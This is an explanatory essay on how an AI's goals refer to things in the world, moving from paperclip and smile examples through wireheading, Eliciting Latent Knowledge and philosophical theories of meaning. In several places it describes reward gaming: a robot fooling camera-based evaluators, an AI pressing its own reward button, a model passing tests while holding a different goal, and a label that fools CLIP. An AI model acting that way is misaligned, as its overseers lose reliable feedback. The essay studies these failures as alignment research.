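The next table compares three goals across three actions. The agent can press a button that fills its camera image with a thousand clips, print 100 photographs and put them in a drawer, or make two steel clips where the camera can't see them.

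| What the goal counts | Press the button | Print 100 photographs | Make 2 steel clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in the camera image | +1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Steel clips in the world | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Steel clips and photographs of clips in the world | 0 | +100 | +2 |

The last two agents both reject the false feed, but one of them fills drawers with photographs. That agent isn't deluded, because the drawers contain what it believes they contain. The example also suggests a way to tell the goals apart, since an agent with a goal about its camera image has no use for photographs it will never see.

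The zero for the last goal is based on counting only printed photographs. If the category also includes digital images, the false feed might contain a paperclip, or a new one in every frame. Pressing the button would then be a way to make paperclips, even though it would blind an agent that wanted steel ones.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A better model corrects such mistakes, just as touching a photograph corrects a robot that took it for a paperclip, but it doesn't change what counts toward the agent's goal.

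### Which cause of a picture the goal refers to

Hibbard's agent learns its model after its designers have written its utility function, so they can't know in advance how the model will represent a paperclip. He proposes that they supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the agent to match to something in its model. He doesn't give the details of the matching. If the specification is a folder of paperclip photographs, the best match in the model could easily be photographs of paperclips.

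One could instead define paperclips as whatever caused the photographs. This wouldn't work with AIXI's programs, because nobody knows how to find causes in an arbitrary program. It might work with a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables and records which earlier variables each one depends on. The agent could use that record to trace a picture back to the things that produced it. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky explains that when we show an AI a strawberry, we want it to learn that a nearby cause of the image is a strawberry, not that a certain pattern of pixels is one.

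But every photograph has many causes. The nearest cause of the pixels is the electrical charge on the camera's sensor, and further back are the lamp, the photographer, the clip and the steelworks. Looking for a cause that all the photographs share may not help, because one photographer might have taken them all. If some of the pictures are computer renderings, their causes include a design file but no clip. The design file in the opening room would then fit the definition better than the steel clip. Philosophers have several theories of why a mental state represents one cause in such a chain and not another, but a designer who writes "the cause" hasn't adopted any of them.

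Human labels add a step to the causal chain. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button itself. The button press would count as a success in both cases.

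Yudkowsky argues that more data won't solve this, because causes closer to the button explain the labels better. In his example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. If this happens in three of 1,000 cases, "there is a strawberry on the pedestal" matches 997 labels, while "something pressed the button" matches all 1,000. A learning system optimized only for accuracy will adopt the second description as soon as it can model people and buttons well enough.

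Experiments also favor the wrong answer. The AI can test whether plastic strawberries count by making one and seeing whether the person presses the button, but she will press it if the strawberry fools her. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the AI may have to describe the possible goals to its users and ask which one they meant. He also considers limiting how complicated the strawberry concept can become, so that it can't include a model of the person at the button. Another option is to have the AI stay close to its examples, even buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Users who took this approach with paperclips would probably get steel clips without settling whether photographs count.

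### Simulators that could change the most likely cause

Even a goal that specifies the right link in the causal chain depends on what the agent believes about that chain. *Probable environment hacking* describes an objection it credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose our AI reasons that a distant superintelligence might simulate many AIs like ours, each receiving the same observations as ours. If our AI expects a million such copies and considers itself equally likely to be any of them or the original, it will assign a probability of one in 1,000,001 to being the original. It will then conclude that the simulator's computer almost certainly caused its pictures of paperclips.

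The simulator could take advantage of this. A machine that wanted influence over our part of the universe could arrange for the most likely cause of the AI's observations to be almost anything it chose. It wouldn't have to contact the AI, because the AI would be reacting to its own prediction of what the simulator does. According to *Probable environment hacking*, the danger arises under three conditions:

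- The AI reasons about what causes its observations and where it is in the world.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to choose as if their decisions also settled what others predict about them.
- Its goal depends on its beliefs about its environment in a way that such a simulator could exploit.

In *We can imagine two regimes*, Christiano (2015) thinks the danger depends on how strongly the AI believes it is in a simulation. If the belief causes only a few errors, people can correct them and limit the damage, as long as a few errors can't be catastrophic. An AI that is 99.999% sure could make tens of thousands of errors first. But Christiano would regard that as a failure to learn, because an AI that has wrongly expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation should stop expecting it.

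Yudkowsky doubts that we can call the belief an error. Simulating an early AI would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so if the plan works, he expects superintelligences to actually run the simulations. Christiano replies that treating oneself as equally likely to be any of the observers is a critical failure of learning, and that describing such beliefs as true or false relies on too many philosophical assumptions.

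It may not matter to the designers of a paperclip maximizer who is right. The original AI controls a real factory, but it has the same evidence as its copies, so it acts on the same belief. Its owners never meant "the cause of these pictures" to refer to part of a distant computer, even if most copies of the AI would be right to interpret it that way.

An AI with a fixed goal might be able to ignore the simulations. Commenters on Christiano's argument point out that it could act as if it were the original, because the original's choices affect far more of the universe. This is harder for an AI that has to discover its goal from its surroundings, since the simulator can tamper with the evidence. Its designers could tell it to disregard simulations, but they would need to formally define which hypotheses it should disregard.

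### An agent that may have hallucinated its paperclips

An agent can be uncertain about the first link in the chain even when no superintelligence is involved. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never entirely rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or that its memories of making them are false, so it has a reason to keep going after it reaches a million. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, makes the same point with ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it can always do slightly better by becoming more certain than by stopping.

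Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has the wrong number of clips, and each recount finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors. If having exactly a million clips is worth 1, then after n recounts its expected utility is

1 − 0.01 × 10⁻ⁿ.

The tenth recount adds only 9 × 10⁻¹², but that is still more than the agent gains by stopping, if it values nothing else that the recount would use up. It could turn a great deal of matter into counting equipment for such gains. The cap on utility that kept an uncertain maximizer making steel clips wouldn't prevent this. A deadline would help, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether it had a million clips in time.

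More cameras would make an error less likely but couldn't remove all doubt, since the agent could still process or remember their images incorrectly. An agent with a goal about its current pixels has much less to check. Goals about objects in the world are usually closer to what designers want, but it is harder for the agent to confirm that it has achieved them.

### People who judge by what the camera shows

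When a person evaluates a machine, the person's judgment takes the place of the program's estimate in the chain. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reported an early example in 2017, from systems trained on people's judgments of which behavior looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't see the gap, so they rewarded the pose. The robot didn't need a concept of deception to learn this, or even to know that people were watching.

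The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More information helps when evaluators can interpret it, but it is less clear what to add when a machine understands its surroundings much better than they do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, took up this problem in 2021. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A common example is a diamond in a vault. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and feed the cameras a false image. The predicted video may look the same in both cases, but to predict it accurately, the AI may have to represent the tampering in its model. ARC wanted to know how to train the AI to report such facts.

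One approach is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about the AI's model. People would train it on situations simple enough that they know the answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this might produce. A "direct translator" converts the AI's model of events into terms that people use. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

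Let z be the state of the AI's model and v(z) the video it predicts. The translator's answer is T(z) and the simulator's is H(v(z)). In training, when people can tell what is happening,

T(z) = H(v(z)),

so both reporters get full marks. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers two situations with identical images, z₁ with the diamond in the vault and z₂ with the diamond gone. Since v(z₁) = v(z₂), the human simulator has to give the same answer in both. The direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

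This is Yudkowsky's problem with the button, except that the labels train a reporter instead of a goal. If people mislabel a few training cases because of a misleading image, the human simulator will reproduce their mistakes and score higher than the direct translator.

One proposal in the prize results is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening in the world. The human simulator as described would fail this test. But a modified version could pass without revealing the theft, by changing some irrelevant detail, such as its choice of words, whenever the diamond was missing.

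ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that somebody will tamper with the cameras. The general idea is to notice when the AI predicts an ordinary image for an unusual reason, such as when the predicted image shows a diamond because of something that happened to the camera's cable rather than because there is a diamond in front of the lens.

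ARC also mentions that somebody could replace the diamond with a fake. The cameras would then be working properly, and the AI would predict an image of a diamond because a shiny object was in the vault. A direct translator could still report the substitution, because people have a concept of a fake diamond and know that it isn't what they wanted to protect. The translator could also describe a simulated paperclip accurately, but if its owners had never decided whether simulations count as paperclips, it would have no settled human concept for deciding whether to count one.

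## What determines which things an agent's goal is about

A reporter can translate an AI's internal states into human terms only if those states are about something. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes a state about one thing and not another, often using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at passing flies, but also at small lead pellets flicked past it. Flies and pellets produce the same state in the frog's brain, and that state triggers its tongue. Most of us want to say the state means "fly" and the frog is mistaken about the pellet. But we could also say the state means "fly or pellet", in which case the frog is right both times.

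The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. He raised it against the simple view that a state means whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a horse that, seen in poor light, triggers the brain activity dogs usually trigger. On the simple view, that activity would mean "dog or horse in poor light". Whatever caused an apparent mistake would become part of the meaning, so nobody could mistake one thing for another.

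The problem also arises for a paperclip detector. Suppose a neural network with a camera has an internal unit that becomes active in front of both steel paperclips and photographs of them. A maximizer uses the network and tries to increase the number of things that the unit represents. If the unit means "paperclip", it misclassifies the photographs, and the maximizer has a reason to improve its detector. If it means "paperclip or picture of one", the detector works perfectly, and the maximizer has a reason to print pictures of paperclips.

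### What training selected the detector to do

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a learned state gets its meaning during a learning period. While a child learns to recognize paperclips, a teacher corrects her until the state occurs only when there is a paperclip in front of her. From then on, the state means "paperclip", and it is an error if anything else triggers it. On this account, a detector trained only on steel paperclips and scenes without paperclips makes a mistake if it later responds to a photograph of a paperclip.

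Fodor objected that no particular moment separates learning from making mistakes. This seems less of a problem for a network, since engineers can stop training it on a known date. But he also argued that we have to consider what would have triggered the state during the learning period. The trainers never showed the detector a photograph of a paperclip, but one would have activated its unit. So even during training, an active unit guaranteed only that the detector was seeing a paperclip or a picture of one.

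Theories based on biological function explain what an animal's internal state represents by what that state helped the animal's ancestors to do. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so for her the state that makes a frog snap means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a flicked pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the state. On her view, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. The pellet fits that description, so the frog has detected it correctly, even though swallowing it does the frog no good.

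Suppose the detector's unit controls a packing arm, and the trainers adjusted the network until the arm packed things that customers could use to hold paper together. Millikan's approach suggests that the unit means "thing that holds paper", which excludes photographs. Neander's suggests that it may mean only "thing with a thin, looped outline", which could include a life-size photograph.

According to Fodor's own solution, called asymmetric dependence, if a state means "paperclip", pictures trigger it only because paperclips do. If paperclips stopped triggering the state, pictures would stop too, but if pictures stopped, paperclips would still trigger it. Engineers could try to test this by retraining the network to ignore photographs and checking whether it still responds to paperclips, then doing the reverse. They might well find that the network responds to both because of their outline.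 Neither response would then depend on the other, and the state would mean something like "looped outline". Fodor accepted a similar result for the frog, whose state he took to be about little dark things.

| Theory | Frog and lead pellet | Detector and photograph, after training on clips alone | Detector and photograph, after training that rewarded both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's learning period | Applies only if the frog learned to snap | Error, unless Fodor's objection succeeds | Correct |
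| Millikan's functions | Error: the pellet isn't food | Error: a photograph can't hold paper | Depends on why photographs earned rewards |
| Neander's functions | Correct: the pellet is small, dark and moving | Probably correct, if the outline matches | Correct |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Correct | Correct, if both responses depend on the outline | Correct, if neither response depends on the other |

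On a function-based theory, whoever decides what training rewards has a large influence on what the detector means. If the trainers rewarded photographs because they wanted clips and photographs in the same bin, the detector performs its function when it responds to either. Its meaning is less clear if they rewarded photographs by accident. Suppose an employee mistakenly approved 100 photographs among 10,000 rewarded cases. The trainers intended the detector to detect clips, but the rewards that shaped it included photographs.

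One could retrain the network without those 100 cases. If the new version still responds to photographs, the accidental rewards probably don't explain the original's response, which looks like a side effect of learning to detect clips. If the new version ignores photographs, training selected the original partly for responding to them. The original is then doing what the trainers rewarded, so they can call its response a mistake only by appealing to what they intended.

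Selection may also fail to single out one meaning. Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. If everything small, dark and moving in the pond was food, the same frogs would have survived whether we say their brains detected food or small, dark, moving things. The reward button in Yudkowsky's example raises the same problem. A function-based theory needs some further reason to say that the unit's function is to detect clips rather than things that get the button pressed.

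Landau and Keren prefer a function-based theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a network's training can give its states meaning. Networks have no evolutionary history, but Shea's theory allows functions to come from learning and design as well. The usual test case for things without an evolutionary history is the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. A strict function-based theory implies that Swampman's brain states mean nothing, because evolution never selected them for anything. On Shea's theory, they would come to mean something as Swampman interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results.

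### The history of the word "paperclip"

Many systems now receive their goals as sentences, so it also matters what the word "paperclip" refers to when a machine uses it. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word's reference depends largely on its history and very little on what the speaker knows. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet has studied chemistry. He also observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts.

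*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies these arguments to language models. It compares a column of ants that happens to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student named Luke, who produces the same sentence after reading a single, mistaken article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's sentence is about Peano because his use of the name has a history that leads back to Peano, even though everything of substance he believes about Peano is really true of Kurt Gödel. The ants' pattern has no such history, so it isn't about anyone.

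A language model has never handled a paperclip, but it learned from text written by people who have. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its words may refer for the same reason Luke's do, though they don't claim to have proved this. Reference might require the model to belong to a community of speakers, or at least to have some minimal intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can meet either condition.

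In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that history alone can't explain reference even for people. He grants that it can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because there was no XYZ around when people used the word. But it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, which was present whenever H₂O was. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much either, because a chemist who asks for warm water for a bath will accept ordinary water, but means something more specific in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag accepts that a language model's words could refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

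An argument similar to Ostertag's about oxygen applies to paperclips. Every paperclip that people have called a "paperclip" was also a paperclip-shaped object. That history alone therefore can't explain why the word refers to paperclips and not to paperclip-shaped objects, including the one-tonne statue. We need something else to exclude the statue, such as what speakers would say about it or what they use paperclips for.

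This debate is mostly relevant to what the designers asked for. If a language model's word "paperclip" refers to paperclips, then a model that repeats its instructions is talking about paperclips. But it could still be pursuing something else, as the machine does when it answers "one" and then presses the button.

### Natural properties and the shape of Europe

Putnam later argued that reference is even less constrained than the water case suggests. If the only requirement is that a speaker's beliefs be true, "paperclip" can refer to photographs of paperclips, as long as we also reinterpret "steel", "paper" and "holds" so that the speaker's sentences are still true. Some such reinterpretation will always work if there are enough objects in the world.

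The American philosopher David Lewis replied that some things are better candidates for reference because they are more natural. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental properties of physics, and other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them in terms of these. When several candidates fit equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. This gives a quick answer to the disjunction problem, because "paperclip or picture of a paperclip" combines two quite different kinds of thing, so "paperclip" is the more natural candidate.

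But Lewis's rule could also exclude ordinary paperclips, which can be steel or plastic and come in several shapes. "Loop of steel wire" is probably a more natural category than "paperclip", since it is easier to define in physical terms. If naturalness could outweigh everything speakers say about paperclips, the word "paperclip" would refer to loops of steel wire, which include some earrings but no plastic paperclips.

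Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, argues against giving naturalness this much weight. He agrees that "gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed category of gold and fool's gold. But informed speakers also judge that fool's gold isn't gold, so naturalness may matter only because speakers already want their word to pick out a natural kind. If naturalness could overrule their considered judgments, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle and we would all be wrong about Europe's borders, which Chalmers finds clearly unattractive.

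If Chalmers is right, speakers decide how natural a category has to be. They may want chemistry to settle what counts as "gold" but be content for "paperclip" to cover several materials. He leaves naturalness a smaller independent role when speakers' judgments are irrational or give no answer. For example, a stationer may have no opinion about whether simulated paperclips count, and naturalness would then seem to favor excluding them. A company that builds virtual offices does have an opinion, and naturalness wouldn't override it.

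### Categories that people don't have

A trained network may have a category that we can't describe, unlike the candidates so far for what a detector means, such as paperclips, looped outlines and things that hold paper. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant a score of 550. The bank says the number measures her creditworthiness, but it can't point to anything in the program's arithmetic that makes this so. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to guess people's favorite films.

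Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether an AI could have contents that no human category matches. In their example, a system searches medical, weather, traffic and other records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a single factor, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor might be a known disease, or it might be something that fits none of our categories. A map-making AI that kept redesigning its own methods could be even harder to understand, because we might not recognize its output as a map.

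A paperclip detector could have a less exotic category of this kind. It might respond to most steel clips, a few photographs, some earrings, and the shadow of a certain chair, because they share a property that helps the network predict its reward. If we asked whether the network counts pictures as paperclips, neither yes nor no would be correct, because it would count only the pictures that have the property.

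Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. We can find a human category similar enough for the purpose, as we do when we describe a painting in words, or we can learn the alien category ourselves, perhaps from examples or by introducing a new word for whatever the system picks out. A similar category may be good enough for conversation, but a maximizer may make only one easily produced thing that belongs to its category and not to ours. A new word doesn't solve this, because people who learned it from examples may never have seen the kind of thing the maximizer makes.

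### The pointers problem

People's goals raise a similar difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth treats a person as an agent who uses a world model to maximize expected utility. The inputs to her utility function are mostly latent variables in that model, such as trees and other people's happiness. She cares about the things themselves, not her estimates of them, so she wants people she will never meet to be happy even though she will never know whether they are.

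This creates a problem for an AI that wants to help her, because her variables are part of her model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't give her what she wants, and it isn't clear what it should do instead. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to someone's latent variables, and what "corresponds" means.

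The AI can use the person's model, but it will predict badly wherever she is wrong about the world. If it instead uses a better model of its own, her utility function may not have any inputs. Wentworth compares this with trying to learn what a text-searching program does without being able to receive any text.

Unlike ghosts, paperclips exist, so when a stationer thinks of the steel clip on her desk, an AI with a good model of the desk should be able to find what she is thinking of, even if it represents the clip as a few sextillion iron atoms. But if she has never considered simulated paperclips, her own model of the world contains no variable that settles whether they are paperclips, so the AI has nothing to match.

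### Whether different minds arrive at the same categories

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that people and machines often divide up the world in the same way, which would make the pointers problem easier to solve. *The Pragmascope Idea* splits the hypothesis into three claims: distant parts of the world affect one another mainly through a small amount of summary information, many kinds of mind come to use these summaries, and the summaries match things that people recognize. Temperature is one such summary, because it lets us predict how a hot object will warm a cold one without knowing what each molecule is doing.

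Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports part of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other:

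P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If Λ meets both conditions, Alice can be sure that it is a function of Bob's variable, as long as Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two observations share, and Λ contains only shared information. The conditions are also necessary for this guarantee, since Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Λ must be recoverable from each of them alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

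Diamonds seem to fit these conditions well. If somebody cuts a diamond in two, they can learn how its carbon atoms are bonded by examining either half. This structure explains most of what the halves have in common, such as their hardness and how they bend light. An alien physicist who had never seen jewelry would have good reason to use the same category. A photograph of a diamond doesn't have this structure, so the category excludes it without anyone writing an exception.

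The clips in a single box are a fairly good case too, since we can learn the thickness of the wire and the positions of the bends from any one of them. Paperclips in general are a harder case. We can learn little from a steel clip about the material or shape of a plastic one from another factory, because they share mainly their use. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay that criticizes work on natural latents for relying on too few examples, raises this worry about chairs. The commenter suspects that "chair" may not be a natural abstraction, because chairs vary a great deal physically and what unites them is that one person can sit on them.

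Wentworth discusses such cases in *What is a Tool?* (2024). People often make plans with gaps to fill later, such as "then I'll remove the screw", and a tool is an object that fills similar gaps in many plans. Someone who sees an unfamiliar tool may have no idea what it is for until they watch somebody use it, so people's agreement about tools must depend partly on how they use them and not just on the objects themselves. Seeing a tool used once may be enough to understand its purpose, because people tend to have similar gaps in their plans. Wentworth calls it a wide-open problem to show that different minds would also have similar gaps.

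The hypothesis seems to apply better to diamonds than to paperclips. An AI that learned from human writing, or watched people in an office, could still acquire our concept of a paperclip, because it would have evidence of how we use them. An AI that studied only the physical properties of objects would have much less reason to. Wentworth points out that we can change which categories are natural by changing what is in the world, for example by building vehicles halfway between cars and trucks. A paperclip maximizer could do the same by making objects halfway between paperclips and pictures of paperclips. If its goal referred to whatever category was most natural at the time, this could change what counted as a paperclip.

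Even a perfect natural latent may not tell us whether pictures count. Let X₁ be a steel clip and X₂ a photograph of another clip from the same box. Both reveal the outline of that model of clip, so the outline meets the redundancy condition. A person and an AI could agree about what this outline is and which objects have it, but still disagree about whether a goal should count all of those objects or only the steel ones, because the theorem is about how to explain observations, not what to value.

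Tests of whether trained networks converge have had mixed results. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks increasingly share a statistical model of reality as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that larger and better networks were more alike in which inputs they represented as similar, even when one network processed images and the other text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that networks converge on common concepts.

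*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measurements of similarity between networks can be misleading. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger networks tend to get a higher best score even if they have nothing in common. Wider layers also raise some similarity scores by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained.

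After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still had similar sets of nearest neighbors for each input. Two unrelated networks would share only a fraction k/(n − 1) of each input's k nearest neighbors among n inputs, or about 1% for ten neighbors among a thousand inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to interpret a strong match in neighbors alongside weak overall similarity.

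Agreement about neighbors is useful, but two networks might both place a paperclip close to a staple and far from a horse and still draw the boundary of "paperclip" in different places. And an image network only receives images, so these comparisons can't show whether it distinguishes a paperclip from a picture of one. Landau and Keren argue more generally that similarity between networks is a kind of correlation, and the disjunction problem shows that correlation alone doesn't determine what a state means. Two networks whose states both mean "paperclip or picture of one" would match as well as two whose states both mean "paperclip".

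Some versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis are at least falsifiable. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth says that one version would be false if fluid flow had a natural kind of high-level description that didn't match a noun, verb, short phrase or anything else in human language.

### Whether behavior is all that matters

An engineer might reasonably lose patience with these questions. Cappelen and Dever give a chapter of their 2021 book to such a person, a dismissive skeptic named Alfred who wants philosophers to go away. The skeptic could argue that, for safety, we only need to know what the machine will do, not what its detector means.

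Two examples support this. Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's state means, but they both expect the frog to snap at the pellet. Or suppose a faulty computer wrote random numbers into its memory and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained paperclip maximizer. On a strict function-based theory, the copy's states would mean nothing, like Swampman's. But the copy would still make everything the original makes, and it would be just as dangerous to people in its way.

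Calling a response an error doesn't prevent it, either. Suppose Millikan's theory is correct and the detector's unit means "thing that holds paper". If the machine has no other way of checking what it makes, it will go on printing photographs, even though the theory counts them as errors. The theory could be worse than having no theory if it led the designers to conclude that their machine had the right goal.

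But the skeptic's claim is convincing only if "behavior" includes everything the machine would do in any situation, and nobody can observe all of that. Kripke made this point with quaddition, an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for larger ones. Someone who has only added small numbers could have been doing either. Similarly, a machine might count only steel clips until there are a trillion of them, then count pictures too. If testers never let it make more than a million clips, it could pass every test.

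Testers therefore have to decide which of the goals that fit their observations are worth taking seriously. Theories of content can help, because each suggests a way a detector might generalize, such as to things that hold paper or to things with the right outline. The testers can then look for objects that fit one description but not the other, such as a clip-shaped piece of foil or a plastic clip with an unusual outline. They can also examine the network itself. Landau and Keren recommend studying how its parts use one another's outputs, which could show whether the packing arm depends on information about depth and material or only about outline.

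Behavior is also an incomplete guide to what people want. Wentworth points out that people's choices can't show how much they value things those choices don't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. By the same reasoning, a stationery firm's past orders for metal and plastic clips can't show whether it would accept simulated ones.

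## What trained AI systems treat as an instance

When engineers teach an AI a category with labeled examples, the examples can leave new cases unsettled, just as a firm's past orders can. Hibbard, who designed the agents with model-based goals, argued with Yudkowsky about this problem for years, though their example was smiles rather than paperclips. In 2001, Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would act as their reward.

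### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins would also satisfy such a goal, and that the AI would seem to work properly until it could make them. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions using a model of the world, and that this model would connect happiness with family life, friends, freedom and enough to eat. He wrote that he is moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never leads him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

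As with his dogs, this works because Hibbard already cares about the real thing. An AI that cared about smiling faces could build the same model and learn from it that a mannequin can hold a smile longer than a person can.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human, and whether an AI with that network as its goal would tile the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a person, which "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI intelligent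 enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* calls the scenario the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and criticizes a related argument for using a strange definition of "intelligence".

Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, since any program can do that by checking whether two images have the same pixels. He asked whether the AI would classify them as its designers hoped, and the images contain no information about what the designers hoped. He illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. All their photographs of tanks came from cloudy days, so the network learned to detect clouds. He pointed out that researchers who wanted a cloud detector could have used the same photographs and labels, in which case learning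 to detect tanks would have been the mistake.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts the ways to sort images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them all is 2 raised to that number. If only four images were possible, there would be 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them. Labels for three of the images would leave two ways, one that counts the fourth image as a smile and one that doesn't. For any number of possible images, however many labels the trainers supply, exactly half of the remaining ways to sort them count a given unlabeled image as a smile.

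A network can learn from examples only if it favors some ways of sorting over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. If its bias resembles ours, it will probably sort new images as we would. According to the essay, neither the examples nor the network's intelligence can guarantee this.

Hibbard did have a reasonable answer to the smiley case. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that nobody corrects a young AI for tiling the galaxy with smileys, because it can't do so yet, and that once it can, the many molecular smiles will far outweigh its trainers' frowns. But trainers can label pictures of things the AI can't yet make. If they showed it ten thousand smileys marked "not a smile", it would probably learn to exclude them.

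This works for a case that somebody has thought of. *Magical Categories* describes a hypothetical AI that learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make those patients hard to classify didn't affect the labels, and the AI couldn't learn them from the pictures. Similarly, labeled office supplies from 1950 would give an AI no information about whether simulated paperclips count. Even familiar cases can depend on why someone is classifying them. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

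Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that the AI would keep relearning how to recognize happiness, with people's agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky answered that tiny speakers chirping their approval might then count as agreement. Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He now thought the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the argument about smileys moot.

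Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A human modified to be easily satisfied may well belong to the category of satisfied humans. Hibbard's admission therefore concerns the easiest members to produce of a category that the AI has learned correctly, and it does not settle the dispute over where the category ends.

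### Photographs, drawings and written names

Researchers can look inside trained networks for evidence about such boundaries. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is a network trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". The paper compares it to neurons that other scientists had found in human patients, such as one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

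This way of grouping things led CLIP to mistake an apple for an iPod. When Goh and colleagues showed it a Granny Smith apple, it gave "Granny Smith" a probability of about 86%. They then stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. A machine that maximized CLIP's iPod score could therefore write labels instead of making iPods.

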